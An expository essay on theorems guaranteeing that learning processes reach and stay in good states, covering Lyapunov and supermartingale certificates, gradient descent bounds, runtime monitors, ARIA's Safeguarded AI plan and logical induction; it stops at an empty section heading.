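# Theorems that a learning process tends toward good states

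## What a theorem of this kind has to state

Some theorems in mathematics and computer science show that a learning system will, with high probability, reach a set of good states and stay there if its learning process has certain properties that someone can check. Probabilists have long proved results of this form about gamblers and random walks. Researchers in AI safety would like such theorems for AI training, because they would give a developer grounds to trust a trained system without first understanding all of its inner workings.

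Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, a developer chooses a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on some data. A program then repeatedly estimates the direction in which the loss falls fastest and moves the parameters a small step that way. This is called gradient descent, or stochastic gradient descent when each estimate comes from a random sample of the data. Reinforcement learning can work without correct answers. The system acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more frequent. Training does this by changing the system's policy, the rule that gives the probabilities of its next action based on everything it has seen and done so far. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a set of probabilities over hypotheses before any data arrive, and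 revises them by Bayes' rule. A system trained by any method may later receive inputs unlike those it trained on, which researchers call distribution shift.

### Reaching the good states and staying there

Each of these methods produces a learning process: a random sequence of states X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on, in which an update rule and some data turn each state into the next. A state can be a list of parameters, a policy or a set of beliefs. Let G be the target set, meaning the states that the theorem counts as good, and let τ be the first step at which the process is in G. The two basic claims are then:

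Reach: P(τ ≤ B) ≥ 1 − δ

Stay: P(Xₙ is in G for every n from τ to τ + T) ≥ 1 − δ′

Here B is the maximum number of steps allowed to reach G, T is the number of steps the process must then stay there, and δ and δ′ are small allowed probabilities of failure. If both claims hold, the process enters G within B steps and stays there for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′.

A process can be certain to reach a target set and still leave it afterwards. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate and Ichtchenko, 2026) introduces its formal definitions with the example of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets $1 at a time on a fair coin. When the money runs out, the casino lends without limit, but a gambler in debt plays with a biased coin that wins with probability (1 − ε)/2. If the target set is debt, the gambler reaches it with probability 1. From a debt of $1, the chance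 of becoming solvent again is (1 − ε)/(1 + ε), or about 82% when ε is 0.1. At that value, each fall into debt has about an 18% chance of being final, so the gambler is in debt for good after five or six falls on average. This process has the property called persistence, which means that it leaves the target set only finitely many times. Recurrence is weaker, since it requires only that the process keep coming back.

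A process is recurrent to G if, from every state, it has at least some fixed chance p > 0 of entering G within k steps. The chance that it has never entered G after m stretches of k steps is at most (1 − p)ᵐ, which tends to zero as m grows, and the same argument applies again whenever the process leaves G. Orey's theorem, which Abate and Ichtchenko take as their starting point, is a more general version. A positive chance with no fixed lower bound may not be enough. In the casino, the chance of recovering from debt is always positive but falls toward zero as the debt grows, so the gambler does not keep returning to solvency.

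An informal version of the same idea has been influential in AI safety. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defined an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve from a broad basin of attraction toward a small set of target configurations, despite disturbances along the way. One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent and can still reach the right answer if its current estimate is overwritten while it runs. Flint takes the basin to include every number the computer can represent, but it is smaller than that. With his step size of 0.001, the program succeeds from any positive start below about 15.9, but a start at −1 leads to minus the square root of two, and from 100 the estimates grow without limit. A theorem has to state where the basin ends, which Flint's definition leaves to be calculated.

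### The five parts

A complete theorem of this kind specifies the process, the property to check, the target set, the source of the randomness and the time span. Two recent results differ widely on these points.

*Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato, 2026) studies programs in which a language model proposes steps of a mathematical proof and a separate program, the verifier, checks them. The state is the list of goals still unproved, and the target is the empty list. The paper shows that a prover which picks the step with the highest estimated chance of success does nearly as well as the best possible prover if its estimates are accurate on the states it visits. If no estimate is off by more than e, the shortfall in the chance of success is at most 2e times the average number of verifier calls per problem. With an average of 20 calls and an error of at most 0.005,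 the shortfall is at most 20 percentage points.

In *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025), Wu, Yin and colleagues consider a system that proposes changes to itself. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test on fresh data. The k-th test has a probability of at most αₖ of passing a change that brings no improvement, and the αₖ add up to at most δ. The probability that the system ever adopts such a change is therefore at most δ.

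| Part | Proof search (Sonoda and colleagues) | Self-modification (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Successive lists of unproved goals | Successive versions of the system |
| Property to check | Accurate estimates of each step's chance of success | Valid tests whose error rates sum to at most δ |
| Target set | The empty list | Versions at least as good as the one before |
| Randomness | The problem, the prover's choices and the training sample | The proposals and the examples in each test |
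| Time span | B calls to the verifier | Unlimited |

The second result is a "stay" theorem with no "reach" guarantee, so a system that rejects every proposal satisfies it without ever improving. Still, a system needs some caution in accepting changes. In 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds each, a system that adopted any change that looked good on eight sample tasks made at least one non-improving change in 76.5% of runs.

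A theorem that holds with some probability has to state what is random, which is easy to overlook. "With probability 99%" can refer to the randomness in one training run, the draw of the training data, or the next question a user asks. In the theorem about proof search, the probabilities are nested. The prover's success rate is an average over problems and its own random choices, and the bound on that rate holds only with high probability over the training sample.

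A related mistake is to confuse a training process with a single trained model. Wu and colleagues point out that one can certify a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model at one moment, by scoring it on newly sampled examples. Certifying the training procedure requires fresh training runs, and even then the certificate covers the average run, not every model the procedure produces. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which argues for the safety of a model that learns by debating another. A developer has to show that (1) training has come close to an equilibrium of the debate game, a state in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone, (2) the model errs in at most a small fraction of cases near such an equilibrium, (3) that fraction stays small once the model is in use, and (4) the setting can tolerate that many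 errors. A theorem about the equilibrium can establish only the second condition.

Whether an average-case guarantee is enough depends on whether the setting can tolerate occasional errors. An average-case guarantee limits how often the system errs on typical inputs, while a worst-case guarantee covers every input in some class. One wrong answer in a thousand may be acceptable from a research assistant whose work others check, but it may not be if a single wrong answer can cause a disaster or if someone can search for the inputs that trigger it. According to *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, the usual remedy for distribution shift is to keep training the system while it is in use, but this gives only an average-case bound and still allows single errors.

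A theorem has to state whether its guarantee holds within a finite time span or only asymptotically, in the limit of unlimited data, time or computation. The gambler falls into debt with probability 1, but the expected number of tosses until then is infinite. It takes about 25,000 tosses for the probability of debt to reach 99%, and about 2.5 million for it to reach 99.9%. Gradient descent can be even slower. *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2025) estimates how long the method takes to come near the lowest point of the loss when the step size η is constant. The expected time grows roughly as exp(E/η), where E depends on the noise and on the barriers the process may have to climb, including those around traps off the direct route. Halving the step size squares the time, for example from a thousand steps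 to a million.

With a constant step size, the method also keeps moving after it arrives. The earlier paper *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2024) found that the method spends most of its time near a region that need not contain the lowest loss. If a theorem defines the target set as "the lowest loss", the process may visit that set but spend most of its time elsewhere.

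For safety, the states a learning process passes through on the way to a good one also matter. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) contains a fairly simple proof that a certain system becomes safe in the limit of enough computation. Because training might pass through dangerous intermediate predictors before then, the paper also contains a harder theorem that covers every step of training and needs an extra assumption. Control engineers handle the same problem with reach-avoid guarantees. The one in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) is a lower bound on the probability that a system reaches its target within a fixed number of steps without entering an unsafe set.

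### Functional and verifiable properties

The "if" part of the theorem should state a property that people can check, and it is often easier to check what a system does than how it works. A functional property concerns only how a system or process maps inputs to outputs. *Formalising the intentional stance* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) makes this precise with the transducer, a mathematical object that describes a system's external behaviour but not its internal state. Two networks with quite different parameters can be described by the same transducer.

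Some properties concern only a program's outputs, such as "the program never prints a password." Others also concern the outcomes of those outputs. For example, whether a program ever gives harmful advice depends on what people do with the advice. Proving a property of this second kind also requires a model of the world, as *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) explains, and the proof is only as reliable as that model.

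Properties also differ in how firmly anyone can establish them, and three grades are enough for most purposes. At the firmest grade, a mathematician can prove the property from the code or from the definition of the process. This is often possible for conditions on step sizes in gradient descent and, in simple settings, for drift conditions, which require the process to improve on average at every step. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee under specified assumptions, and those assumptions deserve as much attention as the guarantee. For instance, the result of Wu and colleagues requires that the self-modifying system cannot rewrite its own examiner.

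The middle grade is a test with a known chance of error. If a system passes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand trials of the same kind. This bound does not extend to other kinds of trial. Testers can broaden what the trials cover by holding back whole requirements as well as examples, as in *Alignment via Generalization* (2026), but they still need an assumption that connects what they tested with what they did not. RESI, a new institute that seeks safe-by-design methods for superintelligent systems, holds that testing cannot establish the absence of important classes of problems. Testing indeed cannot make their absence certain, but a bound on how often a problem occurs is still useful.

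Everything else is an assumption. Sonoda and colleagues assume that a best next step is always among those their prover considers, and many learning theorems assume realizability, which means that the class of models being searched contains a good enough one. Such assumptions may well be true, but a conclusion that depends on them is no more certain than they are. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* makes finer distinctions, with eleven levels of verification that range from no quantitative guarantee to a proof short enough for people to read. Even a large set of clever tests ranks low on that scale if nobody can quantify what the tests missed.

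For large neural networks, most of the desirable properties are still in the lowest grade. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* of a "dire lack of any such guarantees" for the popular deep networks and training methods. Progress since then has mostly been in simplified models. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves a finite-sample guarantee for language models that train repeatedly on their own judgments, but only in a linear setting. Extending it to full Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, is still an open problem.

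### A system that is good 99% of the time

A system can reach a good state quickly and spend most of its time there, yet be unlikely to stay there over a long run. Suppose a process has two states, good and bad, and is known to leave the bad state with probability exactly 0.1 at each step and the good state with probability exactly 0.001. In the long run it is good for 0.1/(0.1 + 0.001) of the time, or about 99%. The "reach" claim is strong, since a process that starts in the bad state becomes good within 44 steps with probability 99%. But the process leaves the good state about once in every 1,000 steps it spends there, so the "stay" claim is weak, and the chance that it lasts 10,000 steps without a lapse is less than one in 20,000.

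A lapse is acceptable if it does little harm and the system recovers quickly, and this one recovers in ten steps on average. But if there is also a catastrophe, a third state with no way out, and the system enters it with probability 0.0001 per step from either of the others, the chance of avoiding it for 10,000 steps is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. Given unlimited time, the catastrophe is certain. Until it happens, the system is still good 99% of the time and random checks would show nothing unusual, so proving that a system tends toward good states does not prove that it is safe.

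The same arithmetic applies to proofs that depend on a model of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property that holds in the model for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a system to have a 99% chance of getting through 10,000 steps without a catastrophe, the risk per step can be at most about one in a million. A tester would need to observe about three million independent steps without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the risk is that low.

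## Proving that a process improves on average at every step

Ruling out a small risk by observation can take millions of trials. A proof can sometimes replace those trials if someone finds a single number that measures how far a process is from the target set and shows that every step lowers this number on average.

The number is the value of a Lyapunov function V, which gives each state a score of zero or more. Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced such functions in 1892 to study the stability of mechanical systems. Without randomness, V can fall at every single step. In a random process bad luck can raise V at any time, so the condition covers only the average:

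E[V(Xₙ₊₁) | Xₙ = x] ≤ V(x) − c, for every state x outside G

Here c is a fixed positive number. In other words, the drift of V is at most −c everywhere outside the target set.

### Arrival time and the risk on the way

This condition alone implies that the expected time to reach G is at most V(X₀)/c, a result called the Foster–Lyapunov theorem. F. G. Foster proved an early version for queues in 1953. In the proof, V starts at V(X₀) and falls by at least c per step on average until the process reaches G. Since V cannot go below zero, its total expected decrease is at most V(X₀). So if τ is the arrival time, c times the expected value of min(τ, n) is at most V(X₀) for every n, and letting n go to infinity gives the theorem.

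If V(X₀) = 5 and c = 0.1, the expected time is at most 50 steps. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k, so the chance of needing more than 1,000 steps is at most 5%. This is a "reach" claim with B = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. Markov's bound is often far above the true probability. It gives 0.5% for needing more than 10,000 steps, but if V never changes by more than 1 in a step, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality gives less than 10⁻²¹.

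The same V also limits how far the process can stray. Until the process reaches G, V is a supermartingale, which means a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value. Ville's inequality applies to every non-negative supermartingale:

P(V ever reaches L) ≤ V(X₀)/L

This holds because, if we stop the process as soon as V reaches L, the expected value of V at the end is still at most V(X₀). If V reaches L with probability p, that outcome alone contributes at least pL to the expected value, so pL is at most V(X₀). If V starts at 5 and the danger level is 100, the chance of touching the danger level before reaching G is at most 5%. The two failure probabilities add up to at most 10%, so the process reaches G within 1,000 steps, without touching the danger level, with probability at least 90%.

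The first of these results requires strictly negative drift. In the casino example, the solvent gambler's money has zero drift. Ville's inequality still applies, but the expected time until debt is infinite.

Staying in G requires a further condition, because nothing so far restricts V once the process has arrived. Suppose that inside G the expected rise of V is at most r per step. The budget argument then shows that the process spends at least a share c/(c + r) of its time in G in the long run. For a share of 99% with c = 0.1, r can be at most about 0.001. The chance that V climbs from v to L within T steps is at most (v + rT)/L. With v = 1, r = 0.001 and L = 100, this bound is 2% for 1,000 steps and 11% for 10,000, but beyond 99,000 steps it exceeds 100% and gives no information. If r is zero, the chance is at most 1% however long the process runs. That is a strong condition, since it implies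 that once V reaches 0 it can never rise again, even by chance.

A suitable V exists whenever the expected time to reach G is finite from every state. The expected remaining time is one such function, since each step outside G lowers it by exactly 1 on average. Usually nobody can compute it, so the practical problem is to find another V and check that it works.

### Neural certificates for machines

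Control engineers use these theorems as a practical method. The process they study is usually a machine, such as a pendulum or an aircraft, moving under a fixed controller, so their results concern the behavior of a trained controller rather than its training. They call V a certificate because anyone who checks that V meets the required conditions can trust the conclusion without knowing how V was found.

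Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced the reach-avoid supermartingale. It is a continuous, non-negative function V that meets three conditions:

- V is at most 1 at every possible starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
- V falls by at least some fixed amount per step, on average, at every state outside the target where V is at most 1/(1 − p).

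If such a V exists, then with probability at least p the system reaches its target without first entering an unsafe state. The numbers above fit this form once V is divided by 5, which puts the start at 1 and the danger level at 20. Since 20 is 1/(1 − 0.95), p is 95%. This is higher than 90% because the guarantee has no deadline.

In this method, V and the controller are both neural networks. One program, the learner, trains both to meet the conditions. A second program, the verifier, looks for states where a condition fails and returns them to the learner as new training examples. The loop ends when the verifier finds no failure or time runs out.

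There are infinitely many states, so the verifier checks the points of a grid and requires a margin at each. The margin depends on Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a function's output can change when its input moves a given distance. If V and its expected next value cannot change by more than the margin between a grid point and its surroundings, success at the grid points implies success everywhere. Žikelić and colleagues certified 93.3% for a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1% for a pendulum and 90.4% for a collision-avoidance task. They also tried to certify three controllers that had been trained only briefly. All three attempts failed with the controllers fixed, but two succeeded, at 96.7% and 80.9%, when the learner could also adjust the controller.

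High probabilities are harder to certify because they need a steeper V. To certify 99.9999%, V has to rise from 1 at the start to a million at the unsafe states, and checking such a steep function takes a very fine grid. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) trained the network to represent the logarithm of V instead, which has to rise only from 0 to about 13.8. With this change and tighter Lipschitz constants, the paper certified probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

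The number of dimensions is an obstacle that is harder to overcome. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) divided the state space into cells and trained V until computed bounds showed that the conditions held throughout every cell. They tested the method on geometric Brownian motion, in which the noise grows with the state, and certified a probability of 95% each time.

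| Dimensions | Cells | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

This improved on the method of *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024), which ran out of memory on the three-dimensional version. That method had produced the first neural supermartingale certificates for random systems that move in continuous time. Kong and colleagues also trained a controller and a certificate together for a three-dimensional model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, which had to move from near-hover to forward flight. The certified probability was again 95%. But each added dimension multiplied the number of cells by 6 to 12.

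For ten dimensions, they checked a million randomly chosen states instead of cells, which took about a minute and a half. The result is a PAC guarantee that, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, the conditions hold everywhere except in a region that makes up at most 0.013% of the state space, as weighted by the sampling. Nothing is known about the system's behaviour inside that region, which could contain a trap. The reach-avoid probability they report for this system, above 99.999%, therefore depends on the conditions also holding there.

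A language model in training has billions of parameters, so no grid could cover its states. V could depend on a few summary numbers, such as the loss, but the drift condition would still have to hold for every parameter setting that produces those numbers. Someone would have to prove that from the structure of the training process.

### When the machine differs from the model

A certificate also depends on a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that starts at distance 10 from its target and stops once it is within distance 1. Each step takes it forward by 0.01 with probability 3/4 and back by 0.01 with probability 1/4. If V is the distance to the target, V falls by 0.005 per step on average, and the theorem gives an expected arrival time of at most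 2,000 steps, while the exact figure is 1,800. If the real ground has a hill between positions 3 and 7, the robot is more likely to slip there. A gentle hill only delays it, but on the steepest hill the example allows, the robot always slips back at position 5 and never arrives, even though the proof is still correct for flat ground.

A monitor can test the certificate while the machine runs by betting against it. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and at each step stakes part of it on V falling by less than the certificate requires. If the certificate is valid, no betting strategy increases wealth on average, so the monitor's wealth is a non-negative supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, so raising an alarm at 20 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% however long the machine runs.

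However, the monitor can miss violations. In a building whose heating lost 8% of its effect, a version that gave more weight to observations from similar states raised the alarm in all 50 runs, after a median of 3,043 observations, while a version that weighted all observations equally never raised it. When Giacobbe and colleagues weakened a different controller by 5%, the first version raised the alarm in only 16 of 50 runs, even though the certificate's condition failed at every step. The lack of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that a certificate is valid. An alarm after 3,000 steps is useful for a heating system but could come too late if a single failure is catastrophic.

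### Gradient descent

For stochastic gradient descent, the natural choice of V is the loss minus its lowest possible value. The standard theorem makes three assumptions. The estimates of the gradient are right on average, with a noise variance of at most σ². The gradient changes by at most M times the distance that the parameters move, so M limits the curvature of the loss. And the step size η is at most 1/M. Writing ∇f for the gradient of the loss f, each step then satisfies

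E[V(Xₙ₊₁) | Xₙ] ≤ V(Xₙ) − (η/2)‖∇f(Xₙ)‖² + Mη²σ²/2

The middle term is the progress from moving downhill, and the last is the damage from noise. The progress exceeds the damage wherever the gradient is large enough. Let G be the set of parameters where ‖∇f‖² is at most 2Mησ². Outside G, V falls by at least c = Mη²σ²/2 per step on average, so the Foster–Lyapunov theorem applies. With V(X₀) = 5, M = σ² = 1 and η = 0.01, the process reaches a gradient of length 0.14 or less in at most 100,000 steps on average. A step size ten times smaller lowers that length to 0.045 but raises the bound to 10 million steps. The gradient goes all the way to zero only if the step size shrinks during training. It is enough that the step sizes add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, a condition that Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro gave in 1951.

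A small gradient does not imply a low loss. Flint's square-root program, which minimises (x² − 2)², stays at x = 0 if it starts there, because the gradient there is zero. Ruling out such cases requires a further assumption, such as ‖∇f‖² ≥ 2μV everywhere for some μ > 0. The expected value of V then shrinks by a constant factor per step until it is near a floor of at most Mησ²/(2μ). Some simple models satisfy this assumption, but a loss with valleys of different depths does not.

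The assumption about M is also more restrictive than it looks. In Flint's program the curvature is 12x² − 8, which has no upper limit. With his step size of 0.001, η ≤ 1/M holds only for x between about −9.2 and 9.2. The program succeeds from positive starts up to 15.9, so the theorem covers only part of the basin of attraction. The losses of deep networks also tend to lack a single M that holds for all parameters, so a theorem about them has to first show that training stays in a region where some M holds.

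Even when every assumption holds, the theorem guarantees progress only on the loss or reward. If that measure is mistaken, the progress is toward the wrong states.

### What V could be for alignment

To use these theorems for alignment, a researcher would need a function V that is low only when the system is good, and a proof that training lowers V on average from every state that training can reach. V might be the rate at which a model gives harmful answers, or the number of serious faults remaining in it. A corrigible system might contribute to the downward drift by helping its overseers find those faults.

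Another candidate is the value function, which many reinforcement learning methods learn. It estimates the total future reward from each state, with each step of delay multiplying a reward by a factor γ below 1. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) proved that, under a suitable reward, a certificate can be derived from the value function of a successful policy. In the simplest case, the system has to keep returning to a target set. The reward is 1 in that set and 0 elsewhere, and the certificate is 1/(1 − γ) minus the value. Each step toward the target removes one factor of γ from the reward to come, so the value rises on average and the certificate falls. The theorem requires that the policy succeeds with probability 1 and that the expected time to reach the target has an upper limit.

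Abate and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 20 by 20 cells with eight different tasks, such as reaching one region while always avoiding another. For each task they compared a policy that succeeds with probability 1 with one that does not. All eight successful policies yielded valid certificates, and none of the others did. This suggests that ordinary training could supply candidates for V with little extra effort, although someone would still have to check a learned value function state by state. They left neural networks and continuous states to future work. For alignment, the reward also has to mark the good states correctly before the value function can measure the distance to them.

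Other researchers have started from what they can measure. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, proposed a Goal Drift Index for systems that repeatedly improve their own work. They use "drift" for movement away from the system's original behaviour, not for the expected change in V. In each cycle a language model answers a task, and the scores of that answer go into a prompt that asks for a better one. The index compares the current answer with the original in four ways:

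index = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × format + 0.12 × vocabulary

The change in meaning, for example, is (1 − s)/2, where s is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the two answers. The "distribution" term compares recent answers as a group with the original ones. Sahoo and colleagues fitted the weights and a threshold of 0.44 to a small set of human-labelled calibration tasks. The process stops if the index passes the threshold.

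The experiments used 189 tasks and Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The quality score rose from 0.672 to 0.795 on programming and from 0.689 to 0.805 on mathematics, but only from 0.678 to 0.704 on questions that test truthfulness. The average index was between 0.32 and 0.35 in all three areas. It is unclear how often the process converged, because the paper gives the figure as 27.5% of tasks in one place and 91.5% in another.

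The index may be a useful alarm, but unlike a certificate, it measures change rather than improvement. It is zero at the start and grows as the system changes, whereas a Lyapunov function starts high and falls as the system improves. A dishonest model that never changed would get the best score, zero, and a model that became honest would score worse. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the index cannot reveal a fault present from the start. A low score also does not mean that the answers are good. The researchers counted 91 fabrications on the truthfulness tasks, where the average index was 0.354, well below the threshold.

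The index also lacks a proved drift condition. In the experiments it rose during the first few cycles and then levelled off. The paper's argument for long-run stability relies on an approximate equation, in which the expected index in the next cycle is L times its present value plus Lμ, where L is a constant and μ is the average gain in quality per cycle. If L is below 1, the index approaches Lμ/(1 − L). With μ = 0.1, this limit is 0.4 when L is 0.8, just under the threshold, but 0.9 when L is 0.9. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on L, which the experiments did not measure.

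A second bound in the paper contains a mistake. Under it, the index grows as the square root of the number of cycles when the average gain in quality is near zero. But the bound adds up the absolute sizes of the gains and losses, and that sum grows in proportion to the number of cycles even if the gains and losses cancel out on average.

A measured V could still be used in a statistical test. The betting monitor needs only the observed values of V and a limit on how far V can fall in one step, so a developer could in principle run it during training with a better-chosen score. It could show, with a known chance of error, that the drift condition had failed, but not that the condition holds at states training has not visited.

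### Safeguarded AI

The most ambitious plan to obtain certificates for advanced AI is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme's director, David Dalrymple, set out the plan in *Safeguarded AI* (2024). He wanted a bound on the probability of harm, rather than tests on a finite list of questions. Like the control certificates, the bound would cover an infinite family of starting conditions.

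The plan has three parts. First, AI systems and human experts together write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a specification of what counts as safe. Second, a developer adapts a powerful AI model to the task so that its behaviour is easier to verify. Third, another AI system searches for a proof that the adapted AI, acting in the modelled world, has at most a stated probability of violating the specification. A simple, separately verified program checks the proof. Dalrymple calls this arrangement a gatekeeper, because the AI may act only within the limits that the proof covers.

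An updated version of the plan relaxed the demand for proof and allowed probability estimates that are correct only asymptotically, provided that their training includes a deliberate search for cases where they fail. The programme's final goal was to demonstrate a verified system that outperforms existing practice in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials.

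In the electricity example, the process in the theorem would be the grid under the AI's control. This avoids having to find a V for billions of parameters, since the proof does not depend on how training produced the AI. The hard part is instead the model of the world, which must include every route by which the AI's actions could cause the harms in the specification. The proof assumes that this model is correct, so Dalrymple's plan requires teams of people to audit the model and a modelling language that they can read.

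## Logical induction and no-regret learning

Unlike the certificates used for control, theorems about logical induction and no-regret learning don't need a function V or a model of the world. Each kind of theorem assumes one condition on the record of a learner's predictions or choices and how they turned out, and derives good long-run behaviour from it. In logical induction, the condition is that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited money by betting against the learner's probabilities. In no-regret learning, it is that the learner does almost as well as the best single action would have done on the same history.

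### Betting on mathematics

Bayes' rule works well for uncertainty about a hidden coin toss, but not for uncertainty about the result of a calculation you know how to do but haven't done. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then every statement implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfectly consistent reasoner would have to be as certain of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating it. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) asked what good beliefs look like for a reasoner that has not had time to work everything out.

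Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. On each day n, the learner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence of a formal language, and traders can buy or sell shares at that price. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A separate program, the deductive process, gradually lists proved sentences. For example, by day n it might have listed every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

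A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, based on the prices so far. It is efficiently computable if its running time on day n is at most polynomial in n. Its orders must change continuously with the prices. Otherwise a trader could buy a sentence such as "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents" at every price below 50 cents and sell it at every other price, so the sentence would have no stable price. If a trader with continuous orders buys at some prices and sells at others, there is a price in between at which it does neither.

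A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a fixed limit but its possible gains do not. Garrabrant and colleagues calculate both by valuing the trader's holdings under every assignment of "true" and "false" consistent with the sentences proved so far. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5, and it gains 50 cents a day forever after that.

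A learner meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market formed by its prices. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a learner a logical inductor and proved that a computable one exists for every deductive process.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

The construction begins with a single trader. The algorithm knows the trader's strategy for the day when it sets that day's prices, so it can look for prices at which the strategy earns nothing. Consider a function that takes any set of prices, raises each price by the number of shares the trader would buy, lowers it by the number the trader would sell, and cuts off the results at 0 and 1. This function is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only sentences that cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost $0, so it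 cannot profit whatever is true. A computer can find these prices only approximately, but it can get close enough that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, and so at most $1 over all days.

The algorithm must then handle every efficiently computable trader at once. It lists the traders and makes a copy of each with every budget b = 1, 2, 3 and so on, scaling down the copy's orders so that it never loses more than b dollars. A single firm combines these copies, giving weight 2^(−k−b) to the copy of the k-th trader with budget b, so the copies can lose at most $2 in total. If some trader exploited the market, one of its copies would gain without limit, and so would the firm, however small the copy's weight. But the algorithm sets its prices so that the firm can gain at most $1, so no trader exploits the market.

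### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many other properties from the criterion by describing a trader that would get rich if the property failed. The simplest is convergence. Suppose the price of a sentence fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy one share each time the price was low and sell it each time the price was high. It would gain 20 cents per cycle, never hold more than one share, and exploit the market. So every price must settle down. (The trader in the actual proof changes its orders gradually near the two thresholds, to satisfy the continuity rule.)

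A similar trader forces the learner to assign high prices to some sentences before they are proved. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. For each input n, the sentence "the output for n is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down but slow to prove. If the price of the n-th sentence on day n stayed below 95 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, make at least 5 cents and repeat. The price on day n therefore approaches $1, even if the proof arrives much later.

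Calibration means that about 80% of the sentences given a probability of 80% are true. Suppose the learner kept pricing sentences from some easily generated list at 80 cents, but in the long run only 60% of them were true. A trader could sell a small fraction of a share in each sentence of a long batch, one share in total. Once proofs had settled the whole batch, it would start a longer one. It would lose at most 20 cents on any batch, and once the batches were long enough, it would gain about 20 cents on each.

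This argument assumes that the proportion of true sentences converges, which need not happen. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a list of sentences in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each group are all true or all false, depending on a digit of π that is too hard to compute in time. A sensible forecaster gives each sentence a probability of 50%. Yet at the end of each group, at least 90% of all the sentences so far share that group's truth value, so the forecaster often looks badly calibrated. For such lists the theorem guarantees only that the forecaster's record comes close to calibration again and again.

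Self-trust means that if the learner supposes it will later give a sentence S a probability above 90%, then on that supposition it should already give S a probability of about 90% or more. Suppose instead that a share in "the price of S will be above 90 cents next year" costs 50 cents, and a share in "S is true, and its price will be above 90 cents next year" costs only 40 cents, which implies a conditional probability of 80%. A trader can buy one share of the second sentence for 40 cents and sell 0.9 of a share of the first for 45 cents, keeping 5 cents. If the price of S is not above 90 cents next year, both positions are worthless and the trader still has the 5 cents. If it is, the trader owes 90 cents, but its own share is now worth as much as a share in S, which is more than 90 cents. If the learner made this mistake forever, the trader would exploit the market.

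The exact theorem replaces the sharp threshold of 90 cents with a gradual one, because S may be about its own future price. Suppose S is "the price of this sentence next year will be below 50 cents". S is then false if that price is 50 cents or more, so the learner is right not to trust such a price. The prices of such sentences approach 50 cents so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side they will fall on.

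### What the criterion leaves out

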